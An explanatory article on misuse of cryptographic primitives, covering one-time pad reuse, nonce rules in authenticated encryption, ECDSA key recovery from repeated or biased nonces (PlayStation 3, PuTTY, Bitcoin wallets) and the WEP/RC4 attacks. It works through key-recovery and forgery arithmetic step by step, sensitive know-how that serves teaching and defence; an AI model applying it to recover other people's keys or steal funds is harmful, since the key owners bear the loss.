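# Misuse of cryptographic primitives by developers who break their conditions of use

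## What a cryptographic guarantee promises and on what conditions

Cryptographic primitives are the basic algorithms, such as ciphers, hash functions and signature schemes, from which programmers build secure systems. Nearly all of them come with conditions of use. For example, the user must never repeat a certain number, must replace a key before it has protected too much data, or must check a server's certificate before trusting the server. Misuse means breaking one of these conditions while running a primitive that is itself sound and free of programming errors. Misuse can remove all the protection a primitive provides. *Error-prone cryptographic designs* (Bernstein, 2015) recounts that Sony signed the software for its PlayStation 3 console with a standard signature scheme but ignored the requirement for a new random number in each signature, and the signatures leaked the company's secret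 signing key.

### Keys, ciphers and the other basic tools

A cipher turns a readable message, the plaintext, into an unreadable ciphertext and back again. A key, a fairly short piece of secret data, controls both directions. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and lacks only the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs stated this principle in 1883, and the textbook chapter *One-Time Pad and the Provable Security Mindset*, from Joy of Cryptography, starts from it.

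A hash function reduces an input of any length to a short value of fixed length, without using a key. With a good one, nobody can find two inputs that share a value. A message authentication code (MAC) is a short value that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver, who has the same key, recomputes it and rejects the message if the two values differ. Digital signatures do a similar job with a pair of keys. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can verify the result with the matching public key. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular name, such as a website's.

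Authenticated encryption hides a message and detects any change to it. *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008) defines a standard interface. Encryption takes a secret key, a nonce (a number that must not be used twice with the same key), the plaintext, and "associated data", such as a network address, which is sent unencrypted but must be protected against tampering. It outputs a ciphertext, usually with a short authentication tag at the end. Decryption returns either the plaintext or only a failure symbol. AES-GCM is the most widely used authenticated encryption algorithm. *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms* (Bozhko) lists TLS 1.3, the protocol behind secure web connections, among the protocols that require authenticated encryption.

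### The one-time pad

The one-time pad is the simplest cipher with a complete proof of security. It needs only the XOR operation (written ⊕), which gives 0 if two bits match and 1 if they differ. Alice and Bob share a random key K exactly as long as the message M, and Alice sends C = K ⊕ M. Any string XORed with itself gives all zeros, so Bob recovers M by XORing C with K.

If Alice encrypts the two-bit message 01 with the key 00, 01, 10 or 11, each chosen with probability 1/4, the ciphertext is 01, 00, 11 or 10 respectively, also with probability 1/4 each. In general, for any n-bit message M and ciphertext C, exactly one key, K = M ⊕ C, encrypts M to C, and Alice picks that key with probability 1/2^n. An eavesdropper therefore sees uniformly random bits whatever Alice wrote, and no amount of computing power helps recover the message.

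All of this depends on Alice drawing the key uniformly at random, keeping it secret, and using it for one message only. Suppose she uses it for two. The eavesdropper XORs the two ciphertexts:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (K ⊕ M₁) ⊕ (K ⊕ M₂) = M₁ ⊕ M₂

XORing two ciphertexts made with the same pad cancels the pad and leaves the XOR of the two messages. In an exercise in Joy of Cryptography, an attacker holds two five-letter ciphertexts under one key and knows that the messages are either "alpha" and "bravo" or "delta" and "gamma". The XOR of the ciphertexts, one letter at a time in hexadecimal, is 03 1E 11 1E 0E. The standard letter codes for "alpha" and "bravo" give exactly that string, while "delta" and "gamma" give 03 04 01 19 00, which matches only at the first letter. XORing "alpha" with its own ciphertext then produces the key. Real attackers seldom have just two candidates, but human language and file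 formats are predictable enough that guessing works there too.

A one-time pad as long as the message is impractical, so a stream cipher expands a short key into a long sequence of pseudorandom bits, called the keystream, and XORs it with the message. AES-GCM encrypts the same way, with a keystream determined by the key and the nonce. Repeating a nonce under the same key therefore encrypts both messages with the same keystream, which is equivalent to using a one-time pad twice.

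### The guarantee as a game

For practical ciphers there is no proof against unlimited computing power. Cryptographers define a game instead and bound how well any attacker with limited resources can do in it. Rogaway (2002), in *Authenticated-Encryption with Associated-Data*, gave the definition that authenticated encryption still rests on. The attacker is a program that sends queries to a black box, each query consisting of a nonce, some associated data and a message. The box holds one of two things: the real encryption algorithm with a random secret key, or a source of random bits that ignores the message and copies only the length of a ciphertext. At the end the attacker outputs 1 or 0, in effect a guess about which box it faced. Its advantage is

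Pr[output 1 with real encryption] − Pr[output 1 with random bits]

An attacker who guesses by coin flip has an advantage of 0, and one who always tells ciphertext from noise has an advantage of 1. An attacker who could learn anything about a plaintext from its ciphertext could also tell the ciphertext from noise, so a small advantage also rules out learning about the plaintext. In a second game, which covers tampering, the attacker queries the real algorithm and wins by producing a new ciphertext that decrypts without an error. The attacker's advantage in this game is the probability of succeeding.

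A security theorem sets an upper bound on the advantage of any attacker with stated limits on running time, number of queries and total data. The bound usually rises as a key is used more. *Usage Limits on AEAD Algorithms* (Günther, 2026) describes how an application can choose a tolerable advantage, such as 2^-60 (about one in a billion billion), and calculate from it how many messages one key may protect. The theorem for AES-GCM also assumes that AES behaves like a randomly chosen shuffle of all possible input blocks. Nobody has proved this, but cryptographers believe it because long efforts to refute it have failed.

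The usage conditions are among the rules of the game. Rogaway's attacker may pick the messages, the associated data and even the nonces, but it may not ask for two encryptions under the same nonce. Rogaway calls attackers that obey this rule "nonce-respecting" and assumes that all attackers do. This is partly because the encryption algorithm is deterministic. An attacker who sent the same query twice would get identical answers from the real algorithm and different ones from the random source, and would win at once without having learned anything interesting. In *Simplifying Game-Based Definitions*, Rogaway and Zhang treat such trivial wins as a general problem in writing definitions, because ruling them out can make a definition complex or unconvincing.

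But the rule excludes much more than trivial wins. A real sender can use the same nonce for two different messages, and the theorem doesn't apply once that happens. Rogaway makes the sender responsible for avoiding this. The damage from a repeated nonce depends on the algorithm. According to McGrew, a repeated nonce in AES-CCM undermines the messages that share it, while in AES-GCM, a related design, it also lets the attacker forge further messages under that key. The standard definition doesn't distinguish between the two designs on this point. Bozhko therefore lists security under repeated nonces as an additional property, which an algorithm can lack and still count as secure.

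### Kinds of usage condition

The one-time pad's guarantee holds only if the key is random, secret and used once. Other primitives have further conditions. Most conditions fall under five headings.

| Kind | What the user must do | Where it has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Never use a nonce or keystream twice under one key | WEP, the original Wi-Fi encryption; AES-GCM |
| Secrecy and randomness | Choose keys and certain other numbers unpredictably, and keep them hidden | ECDSA signatures, including those of the PlayStation 3; keys in the code of Android apps |
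| Quantity | Replace a key before it has protected too much data | Connections that keep one key for too long |
| Fitness for purpose | Pick a primitive whose guarantee matches the job | Password databases that rely on fast hashes or reversible encryption |
| Completing the check | Run every verification step and act on the result | Apps that skip certificate checks; servers that let a JSON Web Token (a signed login token) name its own algorithm |

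Some cases fit more than one row. ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme, needs a new, secret and unpredictable number for each signature, so it belongs in the first two rows. JSON Web Tokens also raise a question of fitness, because a server that lets the sender choose the algorithm can end up using a key with an algorithm it wasn't meant for. Rogaway warns in a footnote that using one key in two mechanisms is generally dangerous, and that designers should consider it only with a proof for that combination.

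Unlike the other conditions, uniqueness and quantity apply to the whole history of a key, so no single call to an encryption function can be judged against them in isolation. Developers have to keep track of which nonces have already been used with the key, and McGrew describes what that involves. If several devices share a key, they must divide the possible nonces among themselves. If a key stays in use after a reboot, the device must save its nonce counter to permanent storage, preferably ahead of use, so that a crash cannot return the counter to an old value. Restoring a virtual machine from a snapshot can still rewind the counter, so developers can break the uniqueness condition even when their encryption code is correct.

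### Misuse, bugs, broken algorithms and leaks

Misuse is one of several ways to lose a guarantee, and news reports about "broken encryption" often don't distinguish between them. The algorithm itself can also fail, because the assumption behind the theorem was false or is no longer true. DES, a cipher from the 1970s, has keys so short that by 2014 anyone could recover one within 24 hours for less than $100, according to *Why does cryptographic software fail?* (Lazar, Chen and colleagues, 2014). A developer who picks DES today is a borderline case, since the cipher is broken and the developer has also ignored whether it is fit for purpose.

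In other cases the algorithm is fine but the library that implements it has a bug. Lazar and colleagues describe the best-known example, in which a duplicated "goto fail" line made Apple's code skip the step that verifies a server's signature. For over a year iPhones and Macs accepted connections from impostors, through no fault of app developers. Information about the key can also leak through a side channel. The attacker in the one-time pad's proof sees only the ciphertext, but a real attacker may be able to measure how long the encryption took or how much power the chip drew, and work out the key from that.

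Verification can fail through a bug or through misuse, with much the same effect. Semgrep's *Crypto is Fine. The Code is Not* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells code-scanning tools, describes a bug that made a financial signing library accept an ECDSA signature consisting of two zeros. The library never checked that the numbers were in the permitted range, and both sides of its final comparison came out as zero. An app misuses such a library if it never calls the verification function or ignores the result.

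Lazar and colleagues sorted 269 publicly reported vulnerabilities from January 2011 to May 2014 by the layer of software that contained the mistake. Libraries accounted for 17% and applications for 83%. In their abstract, they label the whole 83% misuse of libraries, which is too broad because 79 of the 223 application cases are failures to encrypt at all, such as passwords that a program stored or sent in plain text. The other 144 are still about three times the 46 in libraries. They include 42 cases of missing or inadequate certificate checks and 25 of keys written into the program, which are misuse on any definition, and 35 of weak or obsolete ciphers, which are borderline.

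All 15 side-channel cases in that sample were in libraries. A later survey of library vulnerabilities, *Cryptography in the Wild*, attributes 19.4% of them to side channels and 27.5% to flaws in cryptographic design or implementation. In C and C++ libraries, memory errors, which are not specific to cryptography, caused or worsened 48.4% of vulnerabilities. A single patch to a library protects every application that installs it, but misuse has to be fixed in each application separately, by developers who must first discover the problem.

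### Why nobody notices

Developers often don't find out that they have broken a condition, because the program still works. McGrew sensibly suggests testing encryption code whose output is random by encrypting a message, decrypting the result and comparing it with the original. Code can pass this test even if it repeats a nonce, uses a key that anyone can read in the source, or has encrypted far too many messages with the same key. The receiver gets no warning either, because decryption correctly accepts a nonce that has been used before. Each ciphertext in the "alpha" and "bravo" exercise looks like noise, and the damage appears only when someone compares the two.

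Skipped checks are also hard to catch in testing. An app that ignores certificates connects to the genuine server every time its developers try it, and behaves differently from a correct app only when an impostor answers. Lazar and colleagues write that such bugs "violate a complex invariant, rather than crash the program".

*A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography* (Boneh and Shoup, 2015) states, "No amount of unit testing will uncover a security vulnerability in a cryptosystem," which is a little too strong for misuse. A developer who encrypts the same message twice and compares the ciphertexts will catch a nonce that never changes, and one who points an app at a server with a forged certificate will catch a missing certificate check. But developers will think of these tests only if they already know the condition, and the first test would still miss a nonce that repeats only after a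 reboot.

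## Repeated secret numbers in ECDSA signatures and the PlayStation 3 key

Bitcoin and Ethereum payments are signed with ECDSA, and many servers use it to prove their identity. Reusing the secret number in an ECDSA signature exposes the private key, and anyone who has that key can sign anything in its owner's name. This is worse than reusing a one-time pad, which exposes only the messages that share it.

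### How ECDSA signs

For this purpose, an elliptic curve is a set of points with a rule for adding two points to get a third. All users of a curve share a starting point G. Adding G to itself n times gives zero, so the arithmetic is modulo n, meaning only the remainder after division by n matters. On Bitcoin's curve, n is 256 bits long. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG. Computing Q from d is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to compute d from Q.

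To sign a message, the signer takes four steps:

1. Hash the message to a number z.
2. Pick a secret random number k between 1 and n − 1.
3. Compute the point kG and take its x-coordinate, modulo n, as r.
4. Compute s = (z + r·d)/k mod n.

The signature is the pair (r, s). Dividing a by b modulo n means finding the number that gives a, modulo n, when multiplied by b. Modulo 23, for instance, 4/5 is 10, because 5 × 10 = 50, which leaves a remainder of 4. To check a signature, the verifier computes (z/s)G + (r/s)Q. Since Q = dG, this equals ((z + r·d)/s)G, which is kG, so the verifier can check that its x-coordinate matches r without learning k.

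Cryptographers call k a nonce, but it must stay secret, unlike the nonce in AES-GCM, which the sender can transmit openly. Anyone who learns the k used in a single signature can rearrange step 4 to get the private key, d = (s·k − z)/r. Without k, the equation for s has two unknowns, and every possible d fits it with some value of k, so k hides the key much as a one-time pad hides a message.

### Recovering the key from a repeated k

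Suppose the signer uses the same k for two messages with hashes z₁ and z₂. The point kG is the same both times, so both signatures have the same r, and an attacker can spot the repeat at a glance. The two values of s are

s₁ = (z₁ + r·d)/k and s₂ = (z₂ + r·d)/k

Subtracting one from the other cancels the term that contains the private key, which leaves s₁ − s₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/k. The attacker solves this for k and then gets d from either signature:

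k = (z₁ − z₂)/(s₁ − s₂) mod n

d = (s₁·k − z₁)/r mod n

As a small example, let n = 23, d = 7 and k = 5, take r = 9 as given, and do all arithmetic modulo 23. For a message with hash z₁ = 10, the signer computes s₁ = (10 + 63)/5 = 73/5 = 4/5 = 10. For a second message with hash z₂ = 3, the signer computes s₂ = (3 + 63)/5 = 66/5 = 20/5 = 4. The attacker sees only r, the hashes and the two values of s, and computes k = (10 − 3)/(10 − 4) = 7/6 = 5, because 6 × 5 = 30, which is 7 modulo 23. The attacker then computes d = (50 − 10)/9 = 40/9 = 17/9 = 7, because 9 × 7 = 63, which is 17 modulo 23. With 256-bit numbers, a computer can do the same few operations in a fraction of a second.

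### The PlayStation 3

In December 2010 the hacker group fail0verflow told the Chaos Communication Congress in Berlin that Sony had made this mistake. The PlayStation 3 was designed to run only software from Sony or its partners, so each program file carried an ECDSA signature made with one of Sony's private keys. The slides, *Console Hacking 2010* by bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), derive the same two formulas but use k for the private key and m for the random number.

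The group had first found an ordinary programming bug. One of the console's loaders, the small programs that decrypt and start other software, copied a list of revoked programs into its memory without checking the length written in the list. By exploiting this bug, the group obtained Sony's AES keys, which let them decrypt Sony's software but not sign their own. They could then calculate the private signing key from Sony's signatures, because Sony had used a constant where the random number belonged.

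The slide headed "Sony's ECDSA code" showed a joke cartoon of a random-number function that always returns 4 (flyingpenguin, *PlayStation 3 Hacked*). Sony's real constants seem to have been less obvious. According to a comment quoted in a newsgroup discussion with Grieu (2011), each type of loader had a key with its own fixed secret number m, and these numbers followed no pattern. Perhaps somebody at Sony generated one random number for each key and kept reusing it. If so, a reviewer who looked at any one of those numbers would have found nothing wrong with it, and every signature passed verification.

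The PlayStation 3 had resisted hackers for four years. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PlayStation 3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reports that the group attacked it because Sony had removed the option of running Linux. The group promised to release tools within a month that should eventually put Linux on every console sold, according to Engadget's *Hackers obtain PS3 private cryptography key due to epic programming fail?* (2010). Four days after the talk, a hacker outside the group known as GeoHot published the console's root key, which let anyone sign code as if it came from Sony, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011).

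Sony had responded to an earlier attack, a USB device that let people run pirated games, with a software update, but an update couldn't fix this flaw. A table by bushing and colleagues lists most parts of the console's start-up chain as updateable, but not the two at the bottom. One of these, metldr, starts the other loaders. Sony could change the keys higher up the chain, but a console already sold would still accept a loader signed with the leaked root key, and that loader could undo the changes. Only consoles that Sony had not yet built could get a new root key. By then the company had sold over 35 million consoles, according to the conference programme for bushing and colleagues' talk.

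### When k is only slightly predictable

Each k must be completely secret as well as unique, because an attacker who knows a little about each one can combine many signatures to find the private key.

With n = 23 and d = 7 again, suppose the signer never repeats k but always picks it from 1 to 5. The first signature above (r = 9, s = 10, z = 10) gives k = (10 + 9d)/10, which is 1 + 17d modulo 23. Of the 22 possible private keys, only 7, 11, 15 and 19 put k between 1 and 5. The signer then makes a second signature with k = 3, r = 13 (also taken as given), z = 2 and s = 8, so k = 6 + 16d modulo 23. The four remaining keys would make this k equal to 3, 21, 16 and 11 respectively. Only 3 is in the signer's range, so the key must be 7.

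With real keys the principle is the same. If the attacker knows b bits of each k, every signature rules out all but about 1 in 2^b of the candidate keys, and a 256-bit key needs roughly 256/b signatures. Breitner and Heninger, in *Biased Nonce Sense*, tested how many signatures an actual attack needs on Bitcoin's curve when k is too short:

| Length of k in bits | Bits known to be zero | 256 divided by known bits | Signatures used in the attack |
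|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 128 | 2 | 2 |
| 170 | 86 | 3.0 | 3 |
| 190 | 66 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 242 | 14 | 18.3 | 20 |
| 248 | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The attack succeeded 75% of the time in the first row, 95% in the second, and always in the third and fourth.

An attacker can use lattices to find the private key d without trying all 2^256 candidates. A lattice is the set of points reachable by adding whole-number multiples of fixed vectors, like the crossings of a slanted grid but usually in many more dimensions. Each signature gives an equation k = z/s + (r/s)·d mod n, in which the attacker knows everything except k and d. From the known numbers, the attacker builds a lattice containing one vector whose coordinates are the secret values of k, apart from some scaling and two extra coordinates. If every k is smaller than it should be, this vector is unusually short. Standard algorithms, the best known being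 LLL, are good at finding short vectors when there aren't too many dimensions. The attacker reads a k off the vector, computes d, and checks that dG equals the public key.

The known bits needn't be zeros. The attack also works, with little change, if all the values of k start with the same unknown digits, because subtracting one signature's equation from the others removes the common part and leaves small differences. Breitner and Heninger put the practical limit for lattices on a 256-bit curve at a bias of three or four bits. A technique based on Fourier analysis handles smaller biases, but it suits attackers who have billions of signatures. The lattice attack doesn't take an expert. The security company Trail of Bits promises in its tutorial *ECDSA* (2020) that readers who know nothing about lattices will be able to break signatures from a very slightly faulty random number generator.

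### PuTTY

PuTTY, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers over the SSH protocol, had a bias of this kind for about seven years. Its developers had considered the danger of a bad k, but Windows 95 and 98 offered no reliable source of secure random numbers. LRQA's *Flaw in PuTTY P-521 ECDSA signature generation leaks SSH private keys* explains that PuTTY therefore computed k from the private key and the message with the hash function SHA-512. This worked well for DSA, an older relative of ECDSA, where k never had to be longer than the 512 bits that SHA-512 produces.

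In 2017 PuTTY's developers reused the code for ECDSA, including a curve called P-521, which needs a k of 521 bits. According to LRQA, nobody adjusted the length, so the first nine bits of every k were zero. At nine bits per signature, 521 bits would take about 58 signatures. *CVE-2024-31497* (Bäumer, 2024), the announcement by one of the discoverers, says that an attacker needs roughly 60 to recover the key. PuTTY's other curves were also biased, but far too little to exploit.

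SSH encrypts a user's signatures on their way to the server, so an eavesdropper can't collect them, but a malicious server can. Anyone can also collect signatures that are public, such as those on signed changes to open-source code. The file-transfer programs FileZilla and WinSCP included the faulty code as well. Help Net Security's *PuTTY vulnerability can be exploited to recover private keys (CVE-2024-31497)* reports that PuTTY's developers fixed it in version 0.81 by switching to RFC 6979, a standard method for deriving k from the key and the message. But signatures made before the update can still be used to recover the key. Bäumer told users to treat every P-521 key they had used with an affected version as compromised and to remove it from all their servers.

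### Bitcoin wallets

Bitcoin is close to a worst case for repeated secret numbers because its public ledger, the blockchain, permanently stores every signature, and the private key controls the money directly. Hearn's *Android key rotation* (11 August 2013) warned other Bitcoin developers that an Android random number generator meant to be secure was faulty. Some wallets had produced signatures with the same r, so thieves could work out their private keys. Nextgov's *Bitcoin robbers pocket $5,800 through Android wallet app glitch* (2013) reported that forum users had counted at least 55 stolen bitcoins, then worth about $5,800.

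A public alert, *Android Security Vulnerability* (2013), told wallet users to create new addresses and send all their money there. Updating the app wasn't enough, because Android's random number generator had produced their private keys as well as k. Three days later, the Android Developers Blog's *Some SecureRandom Thoughts* (2013) explained that Android had not properly initialised the generator. The wallet developers had correctly asked the operating system for random numbers. The bug was in the platform, but its effect on ECDSA was the same as if they had picked k badly themselves.

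The well-publicized Android bug explains few of the repeats on the blockchain. In *Elliptic Curve Cryptography in Practice* (2013), Bos, Halderman and colleagues found 158 Bitcoin addresses that had repeated a k, and traced only three of the repeats to Android. A single thief had taken 59 bitcoins from these addresses.

Breitner and Heninger made a much larger search in 2018, covering nearly a billion Bitcoin signatures. They recovered 1,296 private keys from repeated values of k and another 302 with lattices. Together these are about 1 in 25,000 of the keys used to sign more than once. This overstates the number of accidents, because 918 of the 1,296 keys were used with the same k, which gives an unusually short r. People seem to have chosen this k on purpose, to clear out tiny balances cheaply.

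Of the 302 keys, 280 had a k of only 64 bits because of a single mistake in bitcore, a JavaScript library for Bitcoin software. An update in July 2014 set the length of k to eight bytes instead of 32. The developers corrected this within a month, but short values kept appearing on the blockchain until June 2015, evidently because some products that used bitcore were slow to install the fix.

Thieves had already emptied the ordinary Bitcoin addresses with a repeated k. The addresses whose keys could be recovered only with lattice attacks still held a total of about $54, according to Breitner (2019) in *Nonce sense paper online*. Breitner and Heninger took this as a sign that thieves didn't yet know about the subtler flaws. Outside Bitcoin, repeats had become rarer. A 2012 scan of SSH servers found vulnerable keys at 24,893 internet addresses, while Breitner and Heninger's 2018 scans found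 them at 80. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the 2012 scan requested only DSA keys.

Thieves made some of the bad signatures. *The curious case of the half-half Bitcoin ECDSA nonces*, by Rowe, Breitner and Heninger, describes a program that built k from half the bits of the message hash and half the bits of the private key. No two messages gave the same k, but a single signature was enough to reveal the private key. No BS Bitcoin's *A New Class of ECDSA Signature Vulnerability Observed in the Wild* quotes the paper's count of 90,000 such signatures and its finding that somebody had used the program for years to empty hundreds of addresses whose keys had already leaked.

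Signers still repeat secret numbers. Jacquot and Donnet, in *Oops... I Did It Again. I Reused my Nonce*, searched six blockchains up to June 2024 and recovered 3,620 keys, 3,278 of them from Bitcoin. They found more than earlier studies partly because they also looked for repeats between different keys. If two people each sign once with k₁ and once with k₂, neither repeats a number under their own key, but their four signatures give four equations in four unknowns, which an attacker can solve for both private keys.

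The vulnerable addresses' peak balances totalled about €101 million at November 2024 prices. Thieves could have taken at most that amount. Most of it was in a few accounts, and two thirds of the addresses never held as much as €100. At least one large theft appears to have happened. In November 2022, somebody withdrew 350 ether, the currency of Ethereum, from a vulnerable address 12 seconds after the owner had deposited it.

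In April 2025 Jacquot and Donnet set traps by putting a few dollars into addresses and then deliberately repeating k. On Bitcoin, attackers tried within the same second to take the money from addresses with a simple repeat. On Ethereum they took about three hours, but they also emptied the addresses that needed the four-equation method. By December 2025 nobody had taken the money from addresses where one Bitcoin signature and one Ethereum signature shared the same k, which suggests that attackers were watching each blockchain separately.

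A far more expensive failure of randomness came to light in 2026 in Coldcard, a small device for storing Bitcoin keys. It affected the private keys themselves rather than k. *Coldcard RNG Flaw Linked to Suspected $88.6M Bitcoin Theft* (Jungco, 2026) reported suspected thefts from 4,585 addresses in August. By November the total had passed $112 million, according to *Coldcard's $112 Million Bitcoin Flaw Hid for Five Years* (Faisal, 2026), which summarises the manufacturer's investigation. A configuration error in March 2021 had made the software use a weaker random number generator instead of the device's good hardware one. On older models, this left about 40 bits of randomness in the recovery phrase from which a wallet derives all its keys, or around a trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all. The phrases looked valid, and at least 15 security reviews missed the error.

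## WEP and the misuse of the RC4 stream cipher

Unlike the ECDSA failures, which came from particular companies and programs, the mistakes in Wired Equivalent Privacy (WEP) were in the standard itself. WEP was the first encryption standard for Wi-Fi, and every manufacturer that followed it sold equipment with the same flaws. It used RC4, then the most widely used stream cipher in software, but allowed keystreams to repeat, encrypted packets under closely related keys, and relied on an error-detecting checksum to stop tampering.

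### How WEP encrypted a packet

Normally everyone on a WEP network shares one secret key, k. Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner, in *Intercepting Mobile Communications*, a paper from July 2001, describe how a device sends a message M:

1. It computes a 32-bit checksum c(M) and attaches it to the message.
2. It picks a 24-bit initialization vector (IV) v and puts it in front of k. The two together are the RC4 key for this packet.
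3. It XORs the message and checksum with the keystream that RC4 produces from this key.
4. It transmits v, unencrypted, followed by the ciphertext.

The receiver reads v, generates the same keystream, XORs it with the ciphertext and accepts the packet if the checksum is right.

The original key k had only 40 bits, because the US government restricted exports of stronger cryptography. An attacker could find it by trying every possible key. Manufacturers responded with "128-bit" versions, which had a 104-bit key and the same 24-bit IV. The longer key made exhaustive search impractical but did little against the attacks described below.

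### Repeated keystreams

The IV was meant to give each packet its own keystream, since two packets encrypted with the same keystream reveal the XOR of their contents. But the secret key k rarely changed, so every repeated IV meant a repeated keystream, and there are only 2^24, or 16,777,216, IVs. Borisov and colleagues considered a busy access point that sends 1,500-byte packets at 5 megabits per second. At that rate, it sends about 417 packets a second and uses up every IV in about 11 hours.

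If devices pick IVs at random, repeats start much sooner. Among n packets there are about n²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1/2^24, so the chance of at least one repeat is roughly 1 − e^(−n²/2^25). The chance reaches one half at n = 1.18 × √(2^24), or about 4,800 packets. At 417 packets a second, that takes about 12 seconds. Borisov and colleagues give a figure of a few minutes, which would fit a quieter network.

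Counting IVs up from zero would at least delay the first repeat. The Wi-Fi cards that Borisov and colleagues examined did this, but they went back to zero whenever somebody inserted them into a laptop, so low IVs were reused often. The standard recommended a new IV for each packet but did not require it, so a manufacturer could have used the same IV for every packet and still complied.

An attacker who knows the contents of one packet can XOR them with the ciphertext to get the keystream, and then read any other packet with the same IV. The attacker can easily arrange to know a packet's contents, for instance by emailing somebody and waiting for them to download the message over Wi-Fi. A patient attacker could build a table of the keystreams for all 16.7 million IVs. The table would take up about 24 gigabytes and let the attacker decrypt everything on the network, regardless of the key's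 length.

### Related keys

RC4 takes a key but no separate IV. WEP put the IV in front of k, so the RC4 keys for different packets differed only in their first three bytes, which anyone could read. Fluhrer, Mantin and Shamir (2001) showed in *Weaknesses in the Key Scheduling Algorithm of RC4* that an eavesdropper can use this to work out k.

RC4 keeps a list S of the numbers from 0 to 255 and does all its arithmetic modulo 256. The list starts in order, with S[0] = 0, S[1] = 1 and so on, and a counter j starts at 0. The key scheduling stage then shuffles the list. For each i from 0 to 255, it adds S[i] and the key byte K[i] to j, then swaps S[i] with S[j]. When the key runs out, it starts again from the first key byte. RC4 then generates the keystream by further swaps and look-ups. The first keystream byte depends on only three entries of the shuffled list. If S[1] = X and S[X] = D, the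 byte is S[X + D].

In WEP, K[0], K[1] and K[2] are the IV, and K[3] is the first secret byte. The attacker waits for IVs of the form (3, 255, V), where V can be almost anything. Suppose that V = 10 and that K[3], which the attacker doesn't know, is 77:

| i | K[i] | New j | S[0] | S[1] | S[2] | S[3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
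| 1 | 255 | 3 + 1 + 255 = 259, or 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 + 2 + 10 = 15 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| 3 | 77 | 15 + 1 + 77 = 93 | 3 | 0 | 15 | 93 |

Now S[1] = 0 and S[0] = 3, so if nothing else changed, the first keystream byte would be S[0 + 3] = S[3] = 93. The shuffle has 252 steps left. The counter i has already passed positions 0, 1 and 3, so their values can change only if j lands on one of them. The probability that j avoids all three in every remaining step is (253/256)^252, or about 5%.

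The attacker can reproduce the first three steps from the public IV, so they know that j was 15 and S[3] was 1 just before the secret byte was mixed in. They also know the first keystream byte, because Wi-Fi packets all begin with the same plaintext byte. If the keystream byte is 93, the attacker sees that 93 was still at position 93 and computes K[3] = 93 − 15 − 1 = 77.

In the other 95% of cases the calculation gives an essentially random answer, spread over 256 values. Among 60 packets with different values of V, the right answer therefore turns up about three times on average and any particular wrong one about 0.2 times. Fluhrer and colleagues estimated that 60 packets give a better than even chance of success. Once K[3] is known, the attacker can follow the shuffle one step further, and IVs of the form (4, 255, V) give K[4] in the same way. A 104-bit key has 13 bytes, so recovering it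 takes about 780 suitable packets. Each extra byte adds only about 60 packets, whereas it would make guessing the key 256 times harder.

Packets suitable for the attack are rare. If a card increments the IV with the first byte changing fastest, a given pair of first and second bytes recurs once every 65,536 packets, so collecting 60 suitable packets requires about 4 million in total. With the last byte changing fastest, Fluhrer and colleagues estimated that about 1 million would be needed. Soon after Fluhrer's group circulated a draft, Stubblefield, Ioannidis and Rubin used the attack to recover a "128-bit" key from one evening's traffic.

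A longer IV, the obvious fix for repeated keystreams, would have made this attack easier. Fluhrer and colleagues calculated that, if IVs are random, an attacker needs 1.31 million packets to recover the next key byte with WEP's three-byte IV, but only 83,600 with a 16-byte IV, the length recommended for a planned revision called WEP2.

Fluhrer and colleagues credit Wagner with publishing the simplest form of the attack in 1995. He seems not to have connected it with WEP. In a 2001 paper, he, Borisov and Goldberg called RC4 "presumed to be secure" and wrote that attacking the cryptography directly "is probably hopeless".

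### A checksum in place of a MAC

WEP's checksum, CRC-32, detects random transmission errors well, but it does not protect against deliberate changes because it is linear: for any two messages x and y of the same length, c(x ⊕ y) = c(x) ⊕ c(y). Encrypting the checksum with a stream cipher doesn't help, since flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext.

Suppose an attacker wants to change M to M ⊕ Δ, where Δ has a 1 at each bit to be flipped. The attacker computes c(Δ), which takes no key, and XORs Δ and c(Δ) into the ciphertext C. Writing R for the keystream and (a, b) for a followed by b, the new ciphertext is

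C ⊕ (Δ, c(Δ)) = R ⊕ (M ⊕ Δ, c(M) ⊕ c(Δ)) = R ⊕ (M ⊕ Δ, c(M ⊕ Δ))

This is exactly what an honest sender would have produced for the altered message, and the attacker needed neither the key nor M.

A four-bit checksum that XORs the two halves of an eight-bit message is also linear, and is small enough to work through by hand. The message 1011 0010 has the checksum 1001. With the keystream 0110 1100 0101, the ciphertext is 1101 1110 1100. To flip the first bit of the message, the attacker XORs the ciphertext with Δ = 1000 0000 followed by its checksum, 1000, and sends the result, 0101 1110 0100. The receiver decrypts this to the message 0011 0010 and its correct checksum, 0001.

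Borisov and colleagues also found ways to read packets by altering them. An attacker can change the destination address in a captured packet to a computer on the internet and send it to the access point, which decrypts and forwards it. The header containing the address has its own checksum, which must be corrected to match the change, but the attacker can keep guessing the correction because the access point silently drops bad packets. If the network has no internet connection, the attacker can flip two bits 16 positions apart and watch for an acknowledgement. The recipient's software sends one only if the two original bits were different, so each attempt reveals a little of the plaintext.

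A message authentication code, which depends on a secret key, would have prevented all of this. The weakness of CRCs against tampering was already well known, and WEP's designers evidently knew about keystream reuse too, or they wouldn't have included an IV. Borisov and colleagues suggest that the designers chose CRC-32 and RC4 for speed and simplicity, and that outside cryptographers would almost surely have caught many of the flaws before the standard was published. Even after publication, researchers had to pay hundreds of dollars for a copy to check it.

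### From millions of packets to thousands

The early attack needed more than five million packets, according to The Register's *Gone in 120 seconds* (2007). In 2004 a hacker known as KoreK reduced this to hundreds of thousands. Tews, Weinmann and Pyshkin's attack of April 2007 needed about 40,000 for a 50% chance of recovering a 104-bit key. *Smashing WEP in A Passive Attack* reports the same success rate with 22,500 packets and less than five seconds of computing on an ordinary PC. Attackers don't have to wait for this traffic, because WEP receivers accept old IVs. They can keep resending a captured request that the network answers, and each answer gives them another packet to analyse.

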